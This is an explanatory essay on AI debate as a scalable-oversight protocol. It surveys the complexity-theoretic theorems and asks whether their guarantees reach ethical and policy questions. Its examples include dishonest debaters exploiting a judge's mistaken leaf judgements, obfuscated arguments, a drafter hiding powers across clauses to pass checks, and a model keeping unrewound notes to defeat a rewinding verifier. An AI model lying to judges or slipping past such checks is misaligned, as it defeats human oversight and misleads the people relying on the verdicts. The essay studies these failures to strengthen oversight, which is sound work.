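# Whether the complexity-theoretic guarantees of AI debate extend to ethical and policy questions

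## What AI debate is and what its first theorem proves

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method along with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, a judge with limited computing power can get correct answers to problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. Later theorems relax some of those assumptions, but they still take the judge's answers as a fixed standard of correctness. That is harmless when the question is how many primes there are below a million. It is less clear what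 the theorems guarantee when the question is whether a city should cap rents or whether it is wrong to eat animals, because the judge's answer is then one more contested opinion.

### The debate game

Some tasks are easy to supervise because a person can show the system what to do. Others are too hard for a person to perform, but a person can still recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. In still harder tasks, a bad answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be flawed too, and so might the criticism of that criticism. Irving and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, proposed letting the two systems keep criticising each other's arguments until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

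The game has five parts:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each agent tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for example to favour whichever agent made the most useful true statement. In training, copies of one model can play both sides, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. To save human time, another model may learn to predict people's verdicts and judge most of the games. After training, the system can answer directly, without a debate.

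The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an agent that lies should expect to lose, and both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. For human judges, Irving and colleagues regard the claim as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings, and they do not claim to have proved it.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents advising someone on a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bob seems to have won because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the losing agent can find nothing that would change the judge's mind again. It deliberately leaves out a great deal, including the beaches, Alaskan summers and Hawaii. The full case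 for Bali is a branching tree of every point and counterpoint, far too large for anyone to read, so a debate follows a single branch. If both agents are strong and each steers towards the branch that suits it best, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can tell which of two Go masters played better from the final score, without understanding the moves.

### From P to PSPACE

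To prove a theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a predicate H, a fixed rule that returns yes or no for every input. H must run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists commonly use this as a stand-in for "feasible". The debaters don't have to run in polynomial time.

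Suppose first that there is no debate and the judge simply answers the question q:

H(q) = 1

The yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time rule can settle alone make up the class P. Now let one AI system hand the judge something to check. The answer to q is yes if

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

and the problems of this form make up the class NP. Whether a school can timetable its classes without a clash is an NP question, because a timetable may be very hard to find but is easy to check. Next, add an opponent. Alice offers x, Bob replies with y, and the judge decides. Alice can force a yes if

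there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, Alice has an argument that survives every possible reply. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂P, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Each further turn adds a quantifier ("there is" for Alice, "for every" for Bob) and moves the game up another level.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable with memory that likewise grows polynomially, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains the entire polynomial hierarchy, as well as problems such as whether the first player can force a win in Go with a cap on the number of moves, or what state a simulated physical system reaches after exponentially many steps.

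Irving and colleagues match these classes with ways of training AI. Supervised learning, where people supply the answers, corresponds to P. Reinforcement learning, where people only grade the system's answers, corresponds to NP. Debate corresponds to the classes above NP, up to PSPACE.

### Theorem 1 and why it is true

Their Theorem 1 is that, for any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H, and a debate length polynomial in the length of the question, for which optimal play gives the correct answer to every instance of L.

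The proof takes two lines. By a standard textbook result, for every L in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time H and a number of turns n such that the answer to q is yes exactly when

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ … there is an xₙ₋₁ such that H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

Each "there is" in the formula represents a move by Alice, and each "for every" represents a move by Bob. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does, and in this sense optimal play answers the question.

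The theorem rests mostly on the textbook result, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why that result holds. A machine that solves L in polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, but a snapshot of its memory at any one moment is short enough to write down. Alice claims that the machine ends in "yes" and writes down the snapshot at the halfway point. Bob picks the half of the run that he says is false, Alice writes down the snapshot at the midpoint of that half, and Bob picks again. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after polynomially many rounds only two neighbouring snapshots remain, and the judge checks whether one step of the machine leads from the first to the second.

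Counting primes works the same way. The method in Irving and colleagues' paper applies to all numbers up to 2ⁿ, but sixteen numbers are enough to show it. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven. She might give four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false because there are two. If her total is false, at least one of her figures must be too, so Bob can always pick a half with a false count. Here he picks the upper half. Alice must now split her three, and she claims two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob picks 8 to 11, which contains only one prime. Alice splits again, claiming one prime in the pair 8 and 9 and one in the pair 10 and 11. Bob picks the first pair. Alice has to place a prime somewhere in it, so she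 says that 9 is prime. Bob picks 9, the judge tests it, and Alice loses.

After the first addition, the judge did three more small ones and tested one number. If the range went up to 2¹⁰⁰, it would contain more than 10³⁰ numbers, but the game would take only about a hundred halvings. If Alice had said six at the start and given true figures at every split, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

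The guarantee covers both cases. Completeness means that an honest defender of a correct claim wins whatever the opponent does, and soundness means the same for an honest critic of an incorrect claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a version that allows for chance. A debate has completeness c if the verdict for a correct claim is yes with probability at least c, and soundness s if the verdict for an incorrect claim is yes with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. The dishonest side may use unlimited computing time in both cases. In the 2018 game nothing is random, so c is 1 and s is 0.

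The 2026 paper shows that any problem debate can solve with a polynomial-time judge also has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input length. In this debate, one debater writes out every step of the judge's calculation, and the other points to a single step that is wrong. For an input of a million bits, the paper estimates that the judge reads around twenty bits.

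### The judge comes second

It is easy to read Theorem 1 as saying that a human judge, helped by debate, can answer any question in PSPACE. That gets the order of the quantifiers wrong. The theorem has the form

for every problem L, there is a judge H such that debate before H solves L

and not

there is a judge H such that, for every problem L, debate before H solves L.

The judge is built to fit a problem that has already been chosen. In the prime game, the judge is a program that can add and test whether a number is prime. In the general proof, the judge is a program that contains the rules of a machine that already solves L, but too slowly to be useful. Anyone who writes such a judge must already have an exact definition of the right answer.

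With a human judge, the order is reversed. The person comes first, with whatever knowledge and opinions they have, and their answers determine the one problem that debate solves. For any fixed yes-or-no judge and any question, either the first debater can force a yes or the second can force a no, but not both. The judge's rule therefore divides all questions into two groups, and the problem that debate before this judge solves is deciding which group a question belongs to. Many different judges may define the same problem.

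Suppose the judge in the prime game believes that 9 is prime, and everything else stays the same. Alice now loses if she truthfully says six. Bob keeps choosing the half that contains 9 until only 9 is left, where Alice's count is zero, and the judge sides with him. If she says seven and counts 9 as prime throughout, Bob cannot beat her, so optimal play yields seven. The theorem still holds, because the debate correctly counts the numbers that this judge calls prime. The judge has made one mistaken leaf judgement (the judge's answer to one of the small questions on which a debate ends), and strong debaters have found it.

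In arithmetic, we can detect a judge's mistake about whether a number is prime because primes have a definition independent of the judge, but nobody has written down a comparable definition of the right answer on rent control. If a correct answer exists and belongs to a problem in PSPACE, Theorem 1 implies that a suitable judge exists as a mathematical object. The theorem does not establish whether a particular civil servant or panel of paid raters is that judge.

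### Four assumptions

The theorem needs four assumptions, and Irving and colleagues are open about most of them.

The theorem places no limit on the debaters' computing power, which is a large assumption even for purely mathematical questions. An honest debater in the original scheme might have to simulate exponentially many steps. "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" (2023) criticizes the scheme for this and replaces it with others in which polynomially many steps are enough. It treats human judgement as a black box (an "oracle") that the debaters and judge can consult.

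The theorem assumes optimal play. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate*, acknowledges no theoretical guarantee that training will reach optimal play, although self-play had worked well for Go and other games. Real systems will at best come close. The 2018 paper expresses the hope that agents close to optimal play would still be trying to be honest, but calls this "far from a solid argument".

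The theorem assumes a judge, H, that can do only polynomial-time work but makes no errors within that limit. The game with the number 9 suggests that a judge that is right 99 times in 100 may produce debates that are right less often than that. Debaters choose where the argument ends, so a side that can reach a single wrong leaf judgement can gain a large advantage from it.

Finally, the judge H can answer only yes or no, so it cannot return "it depends" or "there is no fact of the matter". Irving and colleagues suggest that human judges should reward an agent who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, but this is advice for running debates with people. Theorem 1 does not allow a third answer.

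### What the 2018 authors thought about moral questions

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem only that, in principle, the human supervisor's weakness need not be what limits the method. Debate works above some level of judging ability, and they leave open whether people are above it, since people tend to grade an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

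"AI safety via debate" drew its own evidence from images. In one experiment the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two players took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit announced in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The paper also describes a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. This game was played only informally, but the players found it extremely difficult to lie. If Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, Bob has to claim that the green is a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green just above or below it.

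A lie about a photograph has to be consistent with all the other pixels, but it is not clear what a bad moral argument has to be consistent with, other than the judge's remaining moral opinions. Irving and colleagues grant that someone could easily accept that debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether debate could lead people to give up moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias, and measuring how the bias changes as debates go from one step to two to three. For future work, they propose experiments on value judgements with biased judges, perhaps on questions of fairness, and OpenAI also called for such experiments in its announcement.

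A year later Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed running such experiments with people in all the roles, so that researchers would not have to wait for better AI. They also describe debate as an amplifier, though they offer this as an intuition rather than a finding. If a biased judge is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias, the debates may end up unbiased, but if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, the debates may end up more biased than the judge.

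There is some evidence that debate can move people away from mistaken beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time on their prior beliefs and 57.6% of the time after a debate, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no significant gain. But measuring accuracy requires a known right answer, and the right answer is in dispute for the moral sentiments that worried Irving and colleagues in 2018.

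### Can the debaters find the winning strategy?

Theorem 1 proves that a winning strategy exists for the honest side. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) objects that this is not enough for a training method, because a judge's ability to certify the right answer is no use if the debaters cannot learn to produce it.

They also doubt that an AI system's advantage over people is best understood as raw computing power. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a (quantum) Turing machine can efficiently simulate any computer that could physically be built. If that is right, even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. Where AI seems to do so, as when AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, it has more likely learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

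In this model, debate is a learning problem. The debaters know a set of rules the judge might be using, but not which one. In each round a question arrives, one debater (the Proposer) suggests an answer, and the other (the Responder) argues against it. Both then see the judge's verdict, but never the correct answer. The aim is to propose as few wrong answers as possible.

An example from Lechner and colleagues shows how this can go wrong even with a perfect judge. A question has two possible answers, and the Proposer can open with either a decisive or an indecisive argument. After the decisive argument, the judge always rules for the truth, but after the indecisive one, the judge accepts whatever the Responder argues. A Proposer who starts at random has a one in four chance of picking the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the Responder then lazily echoes the Proposer, the judge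 rules for the wrong answer, the Proposer has no reason to change, and the mistake repeats for ever. The usual standard of minimising worst-case losses does not count this as bad play by the Responder, because in the worst case the Proposer's argument is unanswerable in every round and all replies do equally well. Lechner and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the Responder only on rounds that it could have won. Under that rule, the expected number of mistakes in the example is at most 1.5, however long the game runs.

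Even under the better rule, opposed debaters in a second example can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. This is in tension with the original proposal, which relied on rivalry to expose lies. However, the result shows only that such a case can be constructed, and it assumes that the cooperating debaters are trying to get the answer right, which is what rivalry was meant to secure.

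Their result on faulty verdicts bears more directly on questions of value. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a smaller term. Faulty verdicts can do more harm in learning from debate. For every number d above one, Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which cooperating debaters can make as few as d mistakes if no verdict is faulty, but k faulty verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. The share of wrong answers may then stay above the share of faulty verdicts, however long training continues.

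## Human judgement modelled as an oracle

Theorem 1 models the judge as a polynomial-time rule, and some of the results built on it use the text of that rule. For example, when Alice writes out every step of the judge's calculation so that Bob can point to an error, both must know the calculation. They can read the code of a program that tests for primes, but nobody knows how to write down the rule a person uses to decide whether a clause in a lease is fair. Later theory therefore models human judgement as an oracle, a black box O that takes a question and returns yes or no in one step, with no description of how the judge thinks.

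### Instructions and judgement

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues split a task into instructions, M, and judgement, which they model as an oracle, O. They imagine a researcher who asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. A computer can count the weeks, but deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement, so M sends that query to O. The oracle can also stand for other things whose workings the theory ignores, such as a search engine or a camera.

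The reference process is to run M in full, with a person answering every query. This deliberation would settle the question, but it requires too many human answers to be practical. Debate is meant to reach the same result with far fewer.

The debaters and the verifier can all query O, but only the verifier's queries go to a human rater. A debater instead predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in pre-training and in earlier debates. The debaters can therefore make millions of queries without taking up human time. After training, no person takes part. The two models, Alice and Bob, still debate, and the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

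Mathematically, O is a function that assigns one fixed answer to every question of the right length, including questions nobody has ever asked (another version of the model lets the answers vary at random). The right answer to the whole question is defined as whatever M outputs when O answers its queries. If O's answer is that a sloppy caffeine trial is sound, then the correct review includes that trial.

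### Why one prover is not enough

If the judge were a known program, one AI system would be enough in principle. According to the theorem IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proofs), a single untrusted "prover" can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the correct answer to any PSPACE problem, but has almost no chance of convincing it of a wrong one. According to the PCP theorem, on probabilistically checkable proofs, any solution that a computer can check in polynomial time also has a longer encoding that a verifier can usefully test by reading three bits at random.

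A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties get access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these two theorems do not relativise. The proof of IP = PSPACE shows why. The verifier turns a logical formula into algebra by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The algebra agrees with the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but it also has values at other points, such as x = 3 and y = 5. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover that lies about one of them will almost certainly be caught at a point chosen at random.

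If the formula includes a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a lease is fair, O receives the clause as a string of 0s and 1s. To finish its check, the verifier would also need O's answer for a string containing values such as 3 and 5. That string doesn't encode a clause, so the rater has nothing to judge. A cleverer proof would not help in general, because the theorem is false with probability one for an oracle chosen at random.

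Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give a more general intuition in *How to Avoid Debate*, crediting it to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the result of a computation depends on every oracle answer, a verifier facing a single prover has to check them all. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve each one. If a single prover claims that all of them are fine but one is not, a lawyer who reads 100 clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding the bad one.

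If a second AI system argues against the contract, the lawyer needs to read only the clause that system points to. Theorem 1 also holds when an oracle O is added. Its proof does not depend on how the rule H works internally, so the same proof applies when H can query O.

A single prover might still work with human judges, because people aren't random oracles and tend to answer similar questions in similar ways. But a proof that relied on such regularities would need a description of them. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety at all. The case for that rule is strongest for questions of value, where nobody has a mathematical description of people's answers that a proof could use.

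### Random checks instead of an opponent

Two papers from 2026 need only one prover because they make stronger assumptions about either the computation or the oracle. Chen and colleagues want to avoid debate because it requires two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which argues for the truth. Their alternative works when the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

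The prover first makes a cryptographic commitment to a full list of queries and answers, which prevents it from changing them later. It proves that the claimed output follows from the list. The verifier then opens 2/ε random entries and puts those queries to O. If the output is wrong and the computation is robust, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be false. If ε is 0.01, the verifier makes 200 queries and has about a 13% chance of missing every false answer. Repeating the procedure lowers that chance. This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Another of their protocols is secure without that limit but requires more work from the verifier.

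*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with rewinding, which is possible only because the prover is a computer program. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks another. The model has no memory of the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. In an experiment that used a classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to check computations that made between 256 and 67 million.

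Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that a few changed answers would overturn does not mean much, and rephrasing a question or asking several people can often add robustness. The requirement seems right for some value questions and wrong for others. Suppose a council will adopt a rent cap if it treats most of 1,000 typical households fairly, and a rater would say that it treats 800 of them fairly. Removing the majority would take 300 changed answers, so random checks work well. If the council instead requires that the cap treat nobody unfairly, one changed answer can change the result. Many moral rules about rights have this form, and the verifier then still needs an opponent who can find the one household treated unfairly.

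Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs only one oracle query and does not require robustness, if a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle. The verifier must be able to query that polynomial at arbitrary points, including points that don't correspond to any real question. An algebraic extension of a database can supply values at such points, but a human rater cannot.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, observe that all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgement as a black box, which can be queried but not inspected. For debates that repeatedly split a claim into smaller ones, they prove that no protocol with only black-box access can need substantially less work than theirs. The work their protocol needs depends on how sensitive each split is to error. They conclude that to extend debate to further problems, theorists will have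 to assume more about human judgement than that it can be queried.

### One disputed step

In doubly-efficient debate, unlike the original scheme, the honest debater's work is close to what it would take to solve the problem anyway, and the verifier's work is far smaller still. The simplest version assumes that O is deterministic. Alice claims that M outputs yes on a certain input, Bob disputes this, and they play as follows:

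1. Alice writes out a transcript of all T steps of M, including her predictions of O's answers.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier reads that step and the parts of the transcript it depends on. If the step is a query to O, a human rater answers it. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the guarantee as Theorem 5.3. Let L be any problem that a machine with access to O can decide in T steps, using queries of length l. Then L has a debate protocol in which:

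- the honest debater's running time is at most proportional to T log T
- the verifier's running time is at most proportional to l log T
- the number of human answers is constant, however large T is (in this protocol, at most one)
- the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The proof has two cases. If the right output is yes, Alice writes the true transcript, and any step Bob picks will pass. If the right output is no, a transcript that ends in yes must contain at least one step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Bob runs M himself, finds such a step and points to it.

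The theorem allows cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020. The verifier need not read the whole transcript, and any party can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. This is easy to arrange with language models by deleting the earlier messages and asking the same model again. The halving game, in which Alice supplies snapshots of the machine's memory, also has a doubly-efficient version, but its verifier has to inspect every snapshot. The verifier's work therefore grows with the amount of memory M uses, whereas with cross-examination it does not.

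### Drafting a law

The main example in the 2023 paper is a language model that drafts a law or a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. No formal test can establish this, because the words refer to things in the world and a court ultimately decides what they mean. Human judgement therefore defines correctness, but paying lawyers to read an entire statute for each training label would be very expensive.

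*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the paper, adds the case of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but gained enormous power in New York by drafting laws. According to his biographer Robert Caro, Moses put a few key phrases into bills, and the legislators who sponsored and passed the bills did not realise how much power they were giving him. The post proposes having an equally skilled anti-Moses take part in the drafting.

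Here the model proposes a solution as well as checking one. For such tasks Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove Theorem 7.1. The problem now has the form

there is a w such that M, with access to O, accepts (x, w)

where x is the request and w is the proposed solution, such as a draft law together with an argument for it. Alice first states w, and the debaters then play the three-step game on M's check of w. The costs are about the same as in Theorem 5.3, again with at most one human answer. A proposal that would pass the full review wins, and one that would fail it loses.

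Suppose a rent bill has 400 clauses, and the reviewers worry about powers that arise only from two clauses read together, such as a broad definition near the front and a harmless-looking exemption near the back. At five minutes a pair, a lawyer would need 6,650 hours, or more than three working years, to check all 79,800 pairs. In a debate, Alice predicts the lawyer's answer for every pair, Bob points to one pair, and the lawyer spends five minutes checking only that pair.

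But a modern drafter like Moses could spread the power over three clauses so that no two of them look suspicious together. If M checks only pairs, every step of Alice's transcript is correct, the bill passes, and the theorem still holds. Bob has found a real danger, but he has no incorrect step to point to. Checking every group of three would take about 10.6 million queries. The lawyer would still answer only one of them, but someone has to think to include them in M.

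Theorem 7.1 also assumes that the honest debater already has a good w. It guarantees a reliable check of a proposal, but not that the model can find a good one. A proposal that passes the check also may not be the best one available. Two contradictory rent bills could both pass if a lawyer would approve every step of both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation, which is that the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that people could have checked, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether this excludes much. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so under the extended Church–Turing thesis one can translate the system's reasoning into human-sized steps with only a polynomial slowdown. That slowdown can still be far too large, because the system may have learned a shortcut whose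 human-readable version is about as long as its whole training set. Splitting the long version up recursively runs into obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither can tell which.

### How much the judge has to read

Queries to O are one measure of the judge's effort. In their 2026 paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use another, debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict every time.

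The paper's main theorem is that the problems for which the judge needs to read at most a·log n bits, for some constant a and questions n bits long, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems a PSPACE machine can solve when it also receives a polynomial-length string of advice that is the same for every question of a given length. The class can't be larger because a judge who reads only a·log n bits can ever look at no more than about nᵃ different places, so a table of polynomial length can describe everything the judge might do.

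They also give an exact bound for circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. If a circuit with s gates computes the answer, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. Take a circuit with 2³⁰ gates, which is slightly more than a billion. The judge reads 30 bits to learn which gate Bob means, one bit for the output Alice gave it and two for its inputs, making 33 in all. The judge then looks up whether an "and" gate, say, should give that output for those inputs.

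If the answer to an n-bit question can depend on any of its bits, the judge in any protocol must read at least log₂(n) of them, which is about 20 for a question a million bits long. The paper's estimate of around twenty for such a question is therefore close to the minimum. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If that circuit has n² gates, the bound is 43 bits, still a tiny fraction of the question.

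However, none of the 33 bits involves human judgement. Thirty of them are an address, and the other three go into a logic table that everyone knows in advance. The 2026 paper lists as open problems what happens when the judge is too opaque for the debaters to exploit its structure, and how queries about human values would affect the total. Until someone solves these, the older result, with its single query to O, is the relevant one for ethical questions.

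The model also counts each query as one step, whether it asks if a clause is in plain English or if it is just to limit what people may do with their own property. In the extreme case, M could consist of a single instruction to ask O whether the city should cap rents. Theorem 5.3 still holds for this M, but the debate adds nothing to asking the rater directly, because Alice only predicts the rater's opinion and Bob disputes it before the rater states it. The theorem helps with a value question only if M divides it into smaller questions that the rater can answer better than the original.

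### One human answer, many predictions

In the example of the 79,800 pairs of clauses, the lawyer judges only one pair. The other 79,799 judgements are Alice's predictions, which are accepted because Bob did not dispute them. The same happens when the questions are about fairness to tenants and landlords. A verdict on a policy may therefore contain thousands of value judgements, of which a person has made only one, or none once the system is in use.

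Limited human judgement can still keep Alice honest, because she has to write her whole transcript before Bob chooses a step, and one false prediction anywhere in it can cost her the game. Random audits of a few tax returns can deter cheating on the rest in the same way, and Bob has the further advantage of choosing which step to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore sets the standard that training should give the models the same incentives they would have if human judgement were unlimited.

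The reply depends on Bob knowing what the rater would say. In the model he always does, because both debaters have perfect access to O. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that this may overestimate AI systems, and they leave open whether an approximately correct copy of O would suffice. Two copies of one AI model are likely to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly expect the rater to have no sympathy for a landlord who lets out a room in her own home, Alice writes that down, Bob sees nothing to dispute, and the rater is never asked. This can happen even if both debaters are honest and the rater makes no mistakes.

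The oracle model assumes that a rater has a fixed answer to each of 79,800 questions about fairness, most of which she has never considered. This is less obvious than it is for a count of primes, where every check has a fixed answer even if nobody carries it out. The model also takes M as given, though M may contain value judgements of its own. The council that wants most households treated fairly and the council that wants nobody treated unfairly could reach opposite verdicts on the same rent cap, even if they used the same rater with the same opinions about every household. The basic protocol lets Bob object that Alice has departed from M, but gives him no way to object to M itself.

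When people use such theorems to argue that a particular system is safe, the quality of the human answers becomes an explicit premise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists "good human input" among its assumptions, meaning that human raters, or models that simulate them, must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that reach them. A panel of statisticians could test this assumption for the caffeine review by re-examining some of the trials. For the rent cap, a second panel would produce more opinions about fairness, and someone would still have to decide which panel to believe.

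## Truth, faithfulness and the judge's considered view

Asking a second panel about fairness would settle nothing unless somebody could say what makes one panel's answer better than another's. When a judge faces a moral question, at least four things could count as the right answer, and a guarantee about one of them may not carry over to the rest:

- The independent truth is the answer that is correct whatever the judge thinks, if there is one.
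- The first reaction is what the judge would say on hearing the question, before any debate.
- The implied answer is what the judge's leaf judgements add up to under the reference process.
- The reflective answer is what the judge would conclude after ideal reflection, with full information, unlimited time and the chance to revise any earlier opinion.

A councillor might oppose a rent cap when she first hears of it, yet give answers about particular households that together support it. After a year of reading and argument, she might take back some of those answers and oppose the cap again. If there is a truth about rent caps that doesn't depend on what she thinks, her view could be right or wrong at each stage.

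The theorems are about the implied answer, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct verdict as the output of the instructions M when the oracle O answers M's queries. A debate is faithful if its verdict matches that output. No other standard appears in the definitions or proofs.

### Changing a traveller's mind

The holiday debate that Irving and colleagues used in 2018 shows how the implied answer can differ from a first reaction. In the published version the traveller ends where she began, with Bali, because an expedited passport can reach her in time. If the expedited service took eight weeks instead of two, Bob would have no reply and Alaska would win. The debate would then have overturned her first reaction without replacing any of her standards with somebody else's. She already thought that a trip she can't legally take is no use to her, but she hadn't connected this with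 Bali.

This is why the debate continues after the judge feels ready to decide. If the published debate had stopped at the news that her passport would be late, the traveller would have chosen Alaska, a mistake by her own standards.

In another branch of the tree in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the debater for Alaska objects that Bali is far too hot. The debater for Bali replies that this traveller would rather be too hot than too cold. The Alaska debater then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but loses when the Bali debater replies that it is January. You could check most of these claims with a thermometer and a calendar, but the traveller's preference for heat over cold decides the branch. If she preferred cold, Alaska would win the branch even though the facts about both places were the same.

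Nobody would call either kind of traveller mistaken. When the question is where someone would enjoy going, the standard is her own preferences, and an answer faithful to them is about as good as she could ask for. Holidays are therefore a favourable test case for debate. Many people think that moral questions are different, and that someone can be wrong about whether she may break a promise even when her opinion is settled.

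Even for a holiday, the answer implied by the traveller's present preferences may differ from the one she would reach on reflection. With more time, she might remember that she has been bored by the third day of every beach holiday she has taken, and decide that she cares less about warmth than she thought. Because O's answers are fixed, the debate's outcome follows from her present preferences, including any that she would drop if she thought for longer.

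### The reduction argument

According to what we can call the reduction argument, the theorems promise faithfulness on moral questions and nothing more. It has four steps:

1. The guarantee holds for every oracle. Theorem 1 picks a judge to suit a problem chosen in advance, but in Theorem 5.3, O may be any function from questions to yes or no.
2. Two judges can agree on everything except one moral leaf judgement, and that one answer can decide the output of M.
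3. In that case the honest side wins before each judge, and the two debates end in opposite verdicts.
4. If moral truth does not depend on who is judging, opposite verdicts on the same question cannot both be true.

At least one of the two debates therefore ends in a false verdict despite meeting every condition of the theorem, so the theorem can't guarantee truth by itself.

The gap is easy to see in symbols. Write M(x, O) for the output of M on question x when O answers the queries. The theorem gives

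for every O, the verdict on x = M(x, O)

but to conclude that the verdict is true, one also needs

M(x, O) = the truth about x

for the particular judge who is taking part. Nothing in the proof supplies the second line. If two judges lead M to different outputs, the second line is false for at least one of them. Deduction has the same limitation, because a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion, but its validity doesn't make the premises true.

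This conclusion is fairly modest. The argument does not assume that there are moral truths, since the fourth step begins with "if". It also doesn't show that any actual judge is mistaken, or that debate is a bad way to look for moral truth. A theorem with a further assumption about the judge might well guarantee truth, but someone would have to defend that assumption.

### A promise before two judges

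The second step needs only one example. Maya has promised to help her friend Tom move house on Saturday. On Friday evening an employer offers her work for that day. She would like the work but doesn't need it, and Tom isn't answering his phone. She could pay a removal firm to take her place, and Tom would be no worse off. May she break the promise?

Two judges, Ruth and Samuel, accept the same instructions M. M returns yes if Tom has released Maya from her promise. It also returns yes if breaking the promise would leave Tom no worse off and that is enough to excuse breaking it. The judges disagree only about whether it is enough. Ruth thinks it is. Samuel thinks Maya owes the promise to Tom himself and can't break it without asking him, even if he would be no worse off.

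| Question | Ruth | Samuel |
|---|---|---|
| Has Tom released her? | no | no |
| Would Tom be no worse off? | yes | yes |
| Is that enough to excuse a broken promise? | yes | no |
| Output of M: may she break it? | yes | no |

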